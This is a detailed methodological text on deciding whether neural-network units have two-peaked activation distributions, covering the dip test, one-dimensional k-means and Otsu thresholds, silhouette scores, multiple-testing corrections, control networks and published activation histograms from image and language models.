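A significant dip test indicates that a unit's activations have more than one peak, but it doesn't identify which inputs belong to each peak. A researcher needs a threshold to count the inputs in each group or to replace each activation with one of two values. A common way to find one is k-means clustering with k = 2. This always returns two clusters, even for a unit like D, whose pre-activation is pure Gaussian noise, so the split itself is not evidence of two groups.

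### Finding the best cut

k-means divides values into k clusters so as to minimise the sum of squared distances between each value and its cluster's mean. With many variables, no known fast algorithm guarantees the best division. A single unit is much easier. As Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D*, explain, the best clusters in one dimension are intervals that do not overlap. Two clusters therefore amount to one cut in the sorted values, and n values allow only n − 1 cuts. A computer can try them all:

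1. Sort the values.
2. Compute running sums of the values and of their squares.
3. For each cut, use the running sums to find the sum of squared distances on each side. For m values this is Σx² − (Σx)²/m.
4. Keep the cut with the smallest total.

After sorting, the exact method takes time proportional to n. Most software instead runs Lloyd's algorithm, which starts from two guessed centres, assigns each value to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its values and repeats until nothing changes. The result can depend on the starting guess. *Log-Time K-Means Clustering for 1D Data* (2024) points out that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, treats one-dimensional data like any other and so does not use the exact method.

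Studies that binarise units by "Otsu's threshold" and by "2-means" use the same criterion. *A Threshold Selection Method from Gray-Level Histograms* (Otsu, 1979) introduced the method for separating objects from the background in a grey picture. If a cut puts shares w₀ and w₁ of the values on its two sides, with means μ₀ and μ₁, Otsu's method maximises the between-class variance, w₀w₁(μ₁ − μ₀)². The between-class and within-class variances add up to the total variance, which does not depend on the cut, so maximising the between-class variance also minimises the within-class variance, as k-means does. Otsu worked with histogram bins, but Barron (2020), in *A Generalization of Otsu's Method and Minimum Error Thresholding*, notes that the method works equally well on sorted values with a count of one each.

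### How much variance a cut explains

Otsu also proposed measuring how bimodal a histogram is by η, the share of the total variance that lies between the two classes at the best cut. Shifting or rescaling the values does not change η, and η equals 1 only when the data take exactly two values.

The trouble is that η is high even when there is nothing to find. The best cut through a Gaussian is at its centre. The two halves have means 0.80σ below and above it, so the between-class variance is (0.80σ)², or 2/π ≈ 0.64 of the total. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, prove the general result for Gaussians with any number of variables, of which this is the one-dimensional case. For two equal Gaussians with means 2dσ apart, a cut at the centre explains

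η = [d(2Φ(d) − 1) + 2φ(d)]² / (1 + d²),

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The table gives this and other cases, including the four imaginary units introduced earlier.

| Distribution | Peaks | Share of variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Gaussian (unit D before ReLU) | one | 0.64 |
| Exponential | one, at zero | 0.65 |
| Two equal Gaussians 2σ apart | one, on the verge of two | 0.68 |
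| Unit C (ten evenly spaced classes) | one, flat-topped | 0.73 |
| Unit D after ReLU | one, at zero | 0.74 |
| Two equal Gaussians 3σ apart | two | 0.75 |
| Uniform | none, flat | 0.75 |
| Unit A (one class in ten at 6σ) | two | 0.77 |
| Two equal Gaussians 4σ apart | two | 0.81 |
| Unit B (five classes in ten at 6σ) | two | 0.90 |

A uniform distribution has a clearly higher η than the borderline mixture, whose Gaussians are 2σ apart. Its η is even slightly higher than that of two Gaussians 3σ apart, which have a clear dip between their peaks. So η mostly measures how little of the distribution lies in the tails, and a flat top raises it almost as much as a real dip does.

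Requiring an η above 0.75 excludes symmetric distributions with no second peak when the cut is at the centre, because the uniform distribution has the highest η among these. Skewed distributions with no second peak can still pass. For example, if a ReLU unit is at zero for half of the inputs and spread evenly between zero and some maximum for the rest, its density never rises again after zero, yet the best cut explains 84% of the variance. One of Otsu's own examples, a texture whose histogram he describes as a unimodal peak, has an η of 0.767.

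Unit D after ReLU is also split at an unexpected point, about 0.7σ rather than between the zeros and the positive values. The lower cluster therefore holds all the zeros and about half of the positive activations.

A more careful approach compares η with the value expected from a single cluster. SigClust, a method from genomics, simulates many samples from one Gaussian, splits each with 2-means, and computes how often the simulated split is at least as strong as the observed one. Keefe and Marron (2023), in *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters*, acknowledge that, strictly speaking, SigClust tests whether the data are Gaussian. With enough inputs, unit C would fail this test despite having one peak. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) uses a unimodal reference distribution instead of a Gaussian, which is closer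 to the question here.

### Rare groups and misplaced cuts

Even when a unit has two peaks, k-means may not cut between them. Suppose a small group with share p lies gσ above a large Gaussian group. Separating the small group explains a variance of about pg²σ², while cutting the large group down the middle explains at least 0.64σ², wherever the small group lies. K-means therefore isolates the small group only if g is larger than roughly 0.8/√p, and the exact thresholds are slightly higher. A group with 1% of the inputs has to be 9σ away, although it forms its own peak at 4.1σ. The threshold is 19σ for a group of one in 500, such as airplanes in ImageNet, and 26σ for one in 1,000.

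Below those distances, the split is useless as a detector. With a 1% group at 4.1σ, the cut is 0.1σ above the centre of the large heap, so the upper cluster contains 47% of all inputs, and only about one in fifty of those is from the rare group. The problem is smaller for larger groups but still substantial. A 10% group at 3.3σ, the distance at which it first forms its own peak, ends up in an upper cluster containing 25% of all inputs, most of them from the large heap.

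Lloyd's algorithm also becomes unreliable here. For the 1% group at 9σ, splitting the large group and separating the two groups are almost equally good solutions, and the algorithm can stop at either. Two runs with different starting points could then classify the unit as "on" for 1% of inputs or for 40%.

The same failure occurs in real data. Keefe and Marron examine gene activity in 551 kidney tumours, three of which form a visibly separate group. The algorithm doesn't isolate these three with k = 2, and with k = 3 it splits a large cluster instead. In their smaller example, with 60 points in an elongated cloud and two outliers, correctly separating the outliers from the cloud explains 33% of the variance, while cutting through the cloud explains 57%. Barron gives a one-dimensional example with two flat blocks of unequal size and an empty gap between them. Otsu's method cuts the larger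 block in half instead of separating the blocks at the gap.

To correct this, Keefe and Marron divide each cluster's sum of squares by a power of the cluster's size, which gives small clusters more weight. The power must be chosen carefully, because at 1 the method tends to split off one or two outliers regardless of the data's structure. Barron's method instead fits a Gaussian to each side of every possible cut and discourages implausible variances. In the two-block example, it finds the gap over a wide range of settings. For a single unit, the simplest alternative is probably the two-Gaussian mixture from the previous section, with the threshold set where a value is equally likely to come from either component.

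### The silhouette score

The silhouette score measures how well each value fits its cluster. For value i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other values in its own cluster and b(i) its average distance to the values in the other cluster. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).

An activation's silhouette is close to 1 if it lies well inside its cluster, 0 if it lies on the border, and negative if it is closer to the other cluster. The score of the split is the average silhouette over all activations. With more than two clusters, b(i) is the average distance to the nearest other cluster, and researchers commonly choose the number of clusters, k, that gives the highest score.

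The score cannot be used to choose between one cluster and two. It depends on b(i), which is undefined when k = 1 because there is no other cluster. Even if k = 2 scores higher than k = 3 and k = 4, a single cluster might still fit the activations better.

Setting a minimum score doesn't help much either. A Gaussian split at its centre scores about 0.55, two equal Gaussians 2σ apart score 0.58, and a uniform distribution scores 0.63, so the uniform distribution again scores higher than the borderline mixture. Outliers can also inflate the score. If a large Gaussian sample contains one value 10σ from its centre, putting that value in its own cluster gives an average score of about 0.89, because every other value is far closer to the rest of the sample than to the outlier.

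### Methods that test before they split

Since clustering can't choose between one group and two, some procedures leave that choice to a test. Dip-means is the best known. Motegi and Seki (2024), in *A simulation study of cluster search algorithms*, describe how it treats a cluster:

1. Take each point in turn as a "viewer" and compute its distances to all other points in the cluster.
2. Run the dip test on each viewer's distances. With the original settings, a viewer counts as significant only if its dip exceeds those of all 1,000 simulated uniform samples.
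3. If more than 1% of the viewers are significant, split the cluster with 2-means. Otherwise leave it whole.
4. Repeat on the new clusters until none needs splitting.

Dip-means uses viewers to reduce data with many variables to one-dimensional distances that the dip test can handle, but a unit's values are already one-dimensional. Distances from the viewer at the lowest value are the unit's values shifted by a constant, so testing them is the same as running the ordinary dip test. A viewer halfway between unit B's two heaps is equally far from both, so its distances have one peak. For a single unit, dip-means therefore adds little except computation, since 50,000 inputs have about 1.25 billion pairwise distances. It does avoid a fault of two related algorithms, X-means and G-means, which can divide a single flat or skewed heap. X-means splits a cluster when two Gaussians have a better BIC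 than one, and G-means splits a cluster that fails a test of normality.

The dip test has low sensitivity to overlapping groups. Shahbaba and Beheshti (2014), in *Efficient Unimodality Test in Clustering by Signature Testing*, applied it to two Gaussian groups of 100 values each. It detected them in 3% of samples when they were 2σ apart, 21% at 2.5σ and 94% at 3σ. The 94% figure looks too high, because the true dip at 3σ is only about 0.016, while the threshold for significance at the 5% level with 200 values is about 0.038, and they used a stricter level than 5%.

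*The bixplot* (Montalcini and Rousseeuw, 2026; first released in 2025) presents a more recent procedure for single variables, which extends the boxplot to data with several peaks. The method runs the dip test at the 1% level and draws one body if the test does not reject unimodality. Otherwise, it clusters the values for each k from 2 up to a maximum and keeps the k with the highest silhouette score. The silhouette score cannot assess k = 1, so the method uses the dip test to rule out that case first. The clustering is k-medoids, which minimises absolute distances instead of squared ones, and each cluster must contain at least three distinct values so that a single outlier cannot form a cluster.

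By default, the bixplot uses a random subset of 500 values when given more than 500. Unit A needs around 1,400 inputs to pass even a 5% threshold, so the bixplot would usually show one cluster however many inputs the researcher recorded. Researchers can raise the limit, but clustering then becomes slow. The bixplot also uses k-medoids by default, which is worse than k-means at isolating rare groups. With two clusters, a 1% group would have to be about 33σ away for k-medoids to isolate it, compared with 9σ for k-means. Montalcini and Rousseeuw present the bixplot as a tool for exploring data, not for confirming the number of groups.

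### Why the two clusters always differ

A t-test comparing the two clusters' means will nearly always be significant, even when the unit's values have only one peak, because the split puts the low values in one cluster and the high values in the other. If 200 values from a single Gaussian are split at the centre, the means are 1.6σ apart and the standard deviation within each half is only 0.6σ. The t-statistic is then about 19, when 2 would normally count as significant. With 10,000 values it is about 130.

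The t-test assumes that the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the values. Choosing the threshold on half of the inputs and testing on the other half does not solve the problem, since any threshold also separates high values from low ones in the second half.

Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the effect with penguin measurements in *Post-clustering difference testing*. They used only females of one species, so there should have been no real groups, and divided them into three clusters. T-tests comparing each pair of clusters on four body measurements found a significant difference in 9 of 12 cases.

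Selective inference corrects the p-value for the clustering. The usual p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true means are equal. The corrected one is the same probability among only those datasets that would have produced the same clusters. Chen and Witten (2022) derive it for k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*. Hivert and colleagues use a version that pushes the two clusters together or pulls them apart along one variable, leaves everything else unchanged, and reruns the clustering. The p-value is large if even a small push changes the clusters, because the observed gap is then close to the smallest that could have produced them, and it is smaller the further the clusters can be pushed without changing.

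On the penguins of one species, the corrected tests found no significant differences. A third option in the same paper, which runs the dip test on the variable and ignores where the cut fell, also found none. For one unit and two clusters, this is the dip test on all the unit's values. It is the better choice here because the question is whether there are two peaks, and selective inference assumes Gaussian noise and tests for a difference in means. But it is less sensitive, and on the full data, with three species, it found 2 significant differences, while the better of the two selective tests found 7.

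Selective inference is more useful when a researcher clusters inputs by the activations of a whole layer and then tests which units differ between the clusters. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) covers that case. Comparing class labels between clusters doesn't require selective inference if the labels weren't used to form the clusters.

### A procedure for one unit

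1. Record one pre-activation per input and plot the histogram. If only ReLU activations are available, report the share of exact zeros separately, because a second group may be hidden among them.
2. Run the dip test on all the values, at a level chosen in advance.
3. Fit a mixture of two Gaussians and note the share p of the smaller component. The dip test has little chance of detecting a group of that size with fewer than about 1.2/p² inputs, which is 120 for a 10% group and 12,000 for a 1% group.
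4. If the dip test is not significant, stop. Record the unit as "no second peak found" if there were enough inputs, and as "undetermined" if there were not. Do not report a threshold as if it separated two groups.
5. If the test is significant, find the best 2-means cut by trying every one. Check that it lies in the valley between the peaks. If it runs through a heap, use the point where the two mixture components are equally likely.
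6. Repeat steps 2 and 5 on a fresh set of inputs. Both the significant dip and the position of the valley should recur. A stable threshold alone means little, since the cut through a single Gaussian is just as stable.
7. Report the threshold, the share of inputs above it, the dip and its p-value, and the number of inputs. If η is included, give the benchmarks of 0.64 for a Gaussian and 0.75 for a uniform distribution beside it.

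## From single units to a prevalence figure

Testing every unit in a layer gives a prevalence, the share of units that the chosen method classifies as bimodal. Two researchers can get very different shares from the same network because each has to decide what to treat as a unit, which of its values to test, and how large a dip must be to count.

### Choices that change the count

Activations can have peaks that the pre-activations lack. *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (2022) describes marked peaks near 0 and 1 in the deepest sigmoid layers of networks trained on handwritten digits, but none with ReLU or linear units, and suggests that the sigmoid itself makes bimodality more likely. Measuring pre-activations avoids this distortion. *How far can we go without convolution* (2015) argues that pre-activations should be close to Gaussian whatever the weights, because each is a sum of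 many terms. If so, almost no unit in a wide layer could be bimodal before its activation function. But this argument assumes that the terms are nearly independent, and training can make many units respond together to the same classes.

A normality test cannot replace a test for the number of peaks. *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* (2022) compares pre-activations with a normal distribution of variance 1, so a unit with a single, perfectly Gaussian peak would fail if its variance were different.

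Many language models have more than one pre-activation per unit. In the gated layers that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines, a unit's activation is σ(g)·u, where g and u are different weighted sums of the same input and σ is an activation function. A survey could test g, u or the product, and their distributions can have different numbers of peaks.

If only ReLU activations are available, the exact zeros can make a unit's distribution misleading whether they are kept or dropped. Suppose unit B's two groups lie at −3σ and +3σ. ReLU turns nearly all of the lower group into zeros, so dropping the zeros leaves one peak and B no longer looks bimodal. Keeping them preserves B's two peaks, but also gives two peaks to a unit whose pre-activation is a single Gaussian centred at σ.

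For a convolutional channel, one can take the mean over positions, take the maximum, or treat every position as a unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) and *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) both use the mean. Averaging can reveal or hide a second group, depending on how the noise is correlated across positions. For example, an object that raises a channel by 6σ at 20 of its 196 positions raises the mean by 0.6σ. If the noise is independent across positions, the mean has a standard deviation of only σ/14, so the two groups are 8.6 standard deviations apart. If all positions share the same noise, the groups are only 0.6 standard deviations apart and there is no second peak. The maximum is better at detecting small objects but more sensitive to stray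 extreme values.

*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* instead treats each position as its own unit, which makes the denominator much larger. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 256 channels but 43,264 units if each position is counted separately.

A prevalence figure depends on the dataset as well as the network. Networks often separate their training images more cleanly than new ones, so the count of bimodal units on training data may not match the count on held-out data. The mix of classes also affects the shape of the histogram. A detector for a rare class may have one peak on the full dataset and two on a sample where half the images show that class.

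Including dead units, which never respond, in the denominator lowers the prevalence of bimodal units. If 600 of 4,096 units are bimodal and 1,000 are dead, the prevalence is 15% of all units or 19% of the live ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) removed units whose pre-activation stayed below 0.01 on all the data. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports the dead share separately, so either denominator is easy to recover. The choice of denominator matters when comparing training methods. In *Aurora* (2026), an optimiser called Muon left a large group of dead units in a language model, while a variant of it did not. Without a rule for dead units, the two networks could differ in prevalence even if their live units behaved identically. Software may not flag dead units. The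 dip program of Maechler and Ringach, for example, gives a column of identical values the smallest possible dip, so a dead ReLU unit counts as unimodal.

Finally, a figure for a whole network mostly describes its widest layers, so it is better to report each layer separately.

### Thousands of tests at once

Suppose a layer has 4,096 units and none is bimodal. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still flag about 205 of them (0.05 × 4,096).

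Because the dip test uses a uniform reference, it would be expected to produce 205 false positives only if every unit had a flat distribution. *Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) reports that on simulated Gaussian samples, the test's false-positive rate was 0.3% for samples of 20 to 50 values and practically zero for larger ones. In a layer of 4,096 Gaussian units, that is about 12 false positives with the small samples and at most a couple with the larger ones. A better calibrated test, such as the excess-mass test with a bootstrap, produces a number much closer to 205, so correcting for false positives matters more with such a test.

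The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the units that a survey reports as bimodal. For a limit of 5%:

1. Sort the 4,096 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/4,096.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this limit.
4. Count the units with the k smallest p-values as bimodal.

Suppose 300 of a layer's 4,096 units are clearly bimodal, with tiny p-values, and the other 3,796 have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Counting every p-value below 0.05 gives about 490 units, or 12% of the layer, when the true figure is 7.3%. Benjamini–Hochberg gives about 315 units, or 7.7%, of which about 15 are false positives.

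The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain technical sense. The tests may not meet this condition, because units in one layer receive the same inputs and are connected to the same earlier units. Dividing the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/4,096 ≈ 8.9 makes the guarantee hold under any dependence, but the procedure then misses more units.

The p-values also need enough resolution. If only one unit is bimodal, its p-value has to be below 0.000012 for the unit to be detected. Maechler and Ringach's table is based on about a million simulated samples for each sample size, which is just enough. Their simulation option draws only 2,000 by default, which is too few to distinguish a p-value of 0.0001 from one of 0.00001.

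### Significant but trivial dips

Correcting for multiple tests reduces chance findings, but real dips in density that are too shallow to matter can still be significant. If a distribution has two peaks, its dip statistic converges to a positive constant as the sample size n grows, while the significance threshold shrinks like 1/√n, so any real dip eventually becomes significant. For example, an equal mixture of two Gaussians 2.3σ apart has a density only 5% lower between its peaks than at them. Its dip statistic is about 0.0015, which reaches the 5% significance threshold at roughly 125,000 inputs, a number that surveys of language models easily exceed.

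Di Martino and colleagues go further and write that in large samples the test rejects distributions that really are unimodal, because of noise or slight skew. But in their own simulations, the false-alarm rate for Gaussian samples fell as the samples grew. Skew alone shouldn't cause rejections either, because the dip measures the distance to the closest unimodal distribution, which can itself be skewed. In their main example, the test flags a sample of 100,000 but not a similar sample of 1,000, and the distribution has a small but real second peak.

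They propose standardising the dip by subtracting its average for uniform samples of the same size and dividing by its standard deviation across those samples. A score above 1.85 is significant at the 5% level. The score is less useful as a measure of effect size because it still grows like √n when there are two peaks. In their simulations of one bimodal distribution, the average score was 5.5 for samples of 20 to 50 values and 67 for samples of more than 1,000.

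The proposed remedy for large samples is to compute the score on many random subsets, each with 100 values in the reported tests, and average the results. This makes scores comparable between samples of different sizes. But a subset of 100 contains on average one input from a class that makes up 1% of the data, so the method would miss every detector of such a class. A small second peak may be negligible for some questions, but in a classifier it may be what the researcher is looking for.

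For a survey of units, the raw dip and the depth of the valley are probably more informative than the p-value alone. The depth is how far the density between the peaks falls below the lower peak. Units A and B have dips of 0.015 and 0.093, which makes B look six times as bimodal, but their valleys are 94% and 98% deep. The dip depends on both the separation of the groups and their sizes, while the depth mostly reflects separation. Estimating the depth requires a smoothed histogram, so it depends on the bandwidth.

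Haider and colleagues also used an effect size rather than a p-value to test whether a neuron's activations are close to normal within one concept. Nearly all neurons in a Llama language model passed the test on a set of film reviews, and about 91% passed on a set of encyclopedia entries. Many of them would presumably have failed a test based on a p-value, given enough data.

A very strict p-value threshold does not guarantee a large effect. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain* counts a unit as selective for a category if a t-test against every other category gives t > 7 (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹²). With 288 images per category, a unit can pass if its means are only about 0.6 standard deviations apart. Two equal Gaussian groups form two peaks only if their means are more than 2 standard deviations apart.

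### Why the number of classes changes the answer

The link with excess mass put a ceiling of roughly p/2 on the dip of a unit whose smaller group holds a share p of the inputs. A direct argument confirms it. Let a share 1 − p of the inputs form a single heap with distribution function F₀, and let the remaining share p lie entirely above its peak, with distribution function F₁. Together they have the distribution function

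F = (1 − p)F₀ + pF₁.

The dip is the distance from F to the closest unimodal function, so any unimodal function G near F puts a limit on it. One such G follows F up to the peak of the large heap and jumps by p/2 there, which a unimodal function may do at its mode. After that it equals (1 − p)F₀ + p/2. This accounts for all but p/2 of the probability, which G spreads so thinly over a very long range that its effect on the distance is negligible. Above the peak, the difference is then

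F − G = p(F₁ − ½).

Since F₁ lies between 0 and 1, the difference is never more than p/2 in either direction, and neither is the dip.

With 50,000 inputs, the 5% critical value is about 0.0024, according to the formula that Bauer and colleagues fitted to their table of simulated dips. If there are ten equally common classes, a perfect detector of one class has p = 0.1 and a dip of up to 0.05, about twenty times the critical value. With a thousand classes, p = 0.001 and the dip cannot exceed 0.0005, a fifth of the critical value, so the unit would need about 1.2 million inputs to reach significance.

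Real groups have some spread, which lowers the dip well below the ceiling. The table shows the dip for two Gaussian groups 6σ apart (as in units A and B) and the sample size at which that dip equals the 5% critical value.

| Share of inputs in the smaller group | Highest possible dip | Dip at a gap of 6σ | Inputs needed at 6σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 0.093 | about 30 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 1,400 |
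| 1 in 100 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 280,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00006 | 75 million |

With 50,000 inputs, the test would therefore miss even a unit that detects one class in a hundred, although a threshold halfway between the groups would sort 99.9% of each group correctly. A layer made up entirely of such units would have a prevalence near zero, while a layer of units that each split the classes in half would have a prevalence of 100%.

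When there are many classes, a high prevalence measured with the dip test therefore suggests that the network has units like B, which split the data in half. A low prevalence in that case is not evidence against single-class detectors. A network trained on ten classes can also have a higher prevalence than one trained on a thousand for reasons unrelated to how the units work.

A researcher with labeled data can get around the ceiling by testing each unit on samples in which one class makes up half of the inputs. For 4,096 units and a thousand classes, this takes about 4.1 million tests. But these tests show whether a unit separates a chosen class from the rest, not whether its activations have two peaks over the dataset.

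### Control networks and random directions

A prevalence of 20% is hard to interpret without knowing what prevalence the same method gives when no units are bimodal. Three comparisons are useful, each with the same inputs, preprocessing and thresholds as the main count.

An untrained copy of the network has the same architecture but random weights. If it has just as many bimodal units, the peaks come from the architecture, the activation function or the images, not from learning. For instance, a dataset of bright and dark photographs could produce two peaks in a unit that only adds up pixels. Related properties can also appear without training. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports units selective for particular objects in the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. By contrast, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) describes a group of units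 in the language model GPT-2 Small that tend to be active together, and finds no such group in an untrained copy.

A network trained on shuffled labels goes through the same kind of optimisation as a normal one, but its labels have no connection with what the images show. King, Thompson and colleagues (2019) cite earlier work showing that networks such as AlexNet can memorise random labels. If the shuffled-label network has as many bimodal units as the normal one, fitting labels of any kind is enough to produce the peaks, so they are not evidence that units respond to real classes. Counting bimodal units on both training and held-out images also helps, because peaks that appear only on the training images would suggest memorisation.

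Measuring prevalence along random directions tests whether bimodality is specific to individual units. A random direction is a weighted sum of all the pre-activations in a layer, with random weights scaled so their squares sum to 1. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units with independent noise of equal standard deviation σ. If just one unit separates two halves of the data by 6σ, its typical weight in a random direction is 1/64, so the halves are only about 0.1σ apart along that direction and the second peak vanishes. If all 4,096 units separate the same two halves by 6σ, about 74% of random directions also have a gap above 2σ and therefore two peaks. High prevalence among units with low prevalence among random directions therefore rules out the explanation that the whole layer's activations form two clusters.

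The units are not necessarily the best directions to look at. Klindt and colleagues used k-means to find 256 directions in an early layer of an image classifier. These directions were more interpretable than the layer's 256 units, according to an automated measure of how similar a direction's top images are.

Random sets of units can also serve as a control. The GPT-2 study found that a rarely active unit overlapped less than expected with seven frequently active ones. It and one of the seven were both active on about 18,000 of 500,000 tokens, compared with about 44,000 expected if the two were independent. But 220 of 1,000 random sets with a similar mix of frequent and rare units were at least as exclusive on one measure, so part of the pattern came from the firing rates alone.

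### Published figures

The clearest published result is in Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (2023). They added a linear layer just before the output of an image classifier and trained some networks with a strong penalty on large values in that layer. They then fitted two Gaussians to each unit's values over the whole training set and divided the distance between the two means by the average standard deviation.

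| Training images | Units in the layer | Penalty | Average distance | Smallest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 64 | yes | 19.8 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 64 | no | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 128 | yes | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 128 | no | 1.3 | 0.5 |

With the penalty, even the least separated unit has groups more than 11 standard deviations apart, so the prevalence in this layer is effectively 100%. This also shows that training can produce weights that make a weighted sum far from Gaussian. But the result comes from one layer, on training images, with an unusual training method that strongly compresses the values.

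Sbailò and Ghiringhelli conclude that the two-value description fails without the penalty. They do not report what share of those units is bimodal, and the averages are not enough to determine it. Two Gaussians fitted to unit C, which has one peak, are more than 2.5 apart by the same measure, so an average distance of 2.2 does not establish even borderline bimodality.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* shows histograms for 15 randomly chosen units of GoogLeNet, an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet, and reports that they look unimodal by eye. Finding no bimodal units in a sample of 15 is compatible with a true prevalence of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. A peak from a single class would also be hard to see in these histograms, because ImageNet has a thousand classes.

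The evidence for language models is descriptive, and neither of the following papers counts bimodal units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes the typical neuron's activations in Gemma 3 as sharply peaked at zero with heavy tails on both sides. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports anecdotally that the activations of latents often have several peaks, especially in early layers. Latents are the units of a separate network trained to re-express a language model's activations.

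Some claims that sound like prevalence figures are about differences between units. In the post *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, each feature has one score for how closely it matches a feature in a larger dictionary, and the distribution of these scores has two peaks. The bimodal "leverage" scores in *Aurora* likewise separate dead units from live ones.

No published estimate of the share of bimodal units in an ordinarily trained network appears to come with a stated test, layer and threshold. Firing rates can't be used to estimate this share, because a unit with a single-peaked distribution can have a low or high rate. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, one GPT-2 unit is active on 11.3% of tokens and another on 78.3%. A single Gaussian peak would give about the same rates if it were centred 1.2 standard deviations below zero for the first unit and 0.8 above zero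 for the second.

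## What histograms and firing rates show in trained classifiers

Researchers have been plotting the activations of individual units since the 1990s. Some plot a histogram of a unit's activations over a whole dataset, while others compute the unit's firing rate for each class. Class firing rates are easier to compare across thousands of units, but they don't show the shape of the distribution.

### Bands in a logic network

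István Berkeley, Michael Dawson and three colleagues published an early example in 1995, in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*. They trained a small network on 576 logical arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", to name the type of argument and decide whether it was valid. For each of its ten hidden units, they drew a jittered density plot, which has one dot per input. A dot's horizontal position is the unit's activation, and its vertical position is random so that dots do not cover each other. The dots fell into separate bands, and the researchers looked for properties shared by all the arguments in a band.

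Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes two of these units. Unit 8 had three bands of 192 arguments each, with mean activations of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.82. The bands matched the three logical connectives in the problems: "or", "if … then" and "not both … and". Unit 3 was harder to label. Its activation was near zero for 456 arguments, which had no property in common. Its two smaller bands, near 0.81 and 0.99, each corresponded to a combination of several properties.

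Searching for exactly two groups would misdescribe unit 8, which has three activation bands. The best 2-means cut separates the band at 0.82 from the other two, so it puts two of the three connectives in the same cluster. If the bands are narrow, this cut still explains about 99% of the variance.

These networks used an unusual activation function, and the method of analysis was designed for it. The units, called value units, have a Gaussian activation function. Their output is highest when the weighted sum equals one preferred value and falls towards zero on both sides. Such a function can create two peaks from one. Let z be the distance of the weighted sum from the preferred value, and let the activation be a = exp(−z²/2s²), where s is the width of the curve. If z has a single Gaussian peak centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the density of a is proportional to

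a^(s²/σ² − 1) / √(−ln a).

The density of the activation a always rises without limit as a approaches 1, and also as a approaches 0 if σ > s. In that case, the activations have peaks at both ends even though the weighted sum has only one peak. Researchers can avoid this problem by plotting the weighted sum instead of the output. Gunay (2000) describes this option in *Observing Hidden Unit Activations*.

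Unit 8's bands probably match the connectives so exactly because the inputs are discrete. The activation function cannot explain this match. Two input bits encode the connective, and they occur in only three combinations, so a unit with negligible weights on the other inputs can take only three values. Photographs vary continuously, so there is less reason to expect such clean bands in an image classifier.

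A single band can also represent a mixture of concepts. In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) trained a network of value units on 312 questions about family trees, such as "Who is James's father?". Its six hidden units had between four and nine bands each. One unit had a separate band for each of the six families, but many bands in other units mixed relationships and generations. The network could identify a person within a family only by combining the bands of four units. Piercey and Dawson concluded that bands rarely correspond to single concepts, so even a clearly banded unit can be a general-purpose feature.

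### Histograms in a face-recognition network

*Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* presents histograms for DeepID2+, a much larger network trained on around 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people. The figure given earlier, that about half of activations are at or near zero, comes from the paper's histograms of five randomly chosen units in the top hidden layer, over all the test images.

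A more precise count, over 46,594 validation images, found that the average unit was active on 57% of them, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across units. Like the GPT-2 firing rates, this average is compatible with a single Gaussian pre-activation distribution, in this case centred 0.18 of its own standard deviations above zero.

The paper's histograms for individual people, none of whom were in the training data, are more informative. Some units were active on nearly every photograph of George Bush, for example, while others stayed at or near zero. A unit's activations therefore depend on who is in the picture, and its overall histogram is a mixture of many narrower ones.

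But these units were hand-picked. For each of five people, the paper shows the ten features, out of roughly a thousand candidates, that best distinguish that person from everyone else. The best feature reached about 97% balanced accuracy for some people. For features in the middle of the ranking, activations for the chosen person largely overlapped with those for other people. The examples show that strongly selective units exist in this layer, but not how common they are.

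The paper also reports how accurately the network could still tell whether two photographs show the same person after all 512 units of the layer were binarised. The table gives the accuracies. Joint Bayesian is a trained method for comparing two sets of activations, while the Hamming distance is just the number of units in which the two binary codes differ.

| Features | Comparison method | One network | 25 networks combined |
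| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original values | Joint Bayesian | 98.70% | 99.47% |
| Binarised | Joint Bayesian | 97.67% | 99.12% |
| Binarised | Hamming distance | 96.45% | 97.47% |

With Joint Bayesian, binarising the activations lowers accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The paper concludes that whether a unit is active matters more than how active it is. The loss looks larger in relative terms, since the error rate for a single network rises by almost 80%, from 1.30% to 2.33%. Even a small loss would not imply that the units have two peaks, because hundreds of coarse bits can together preserve most of the differences between faces even if each threshold splits a single-peaked distribution.

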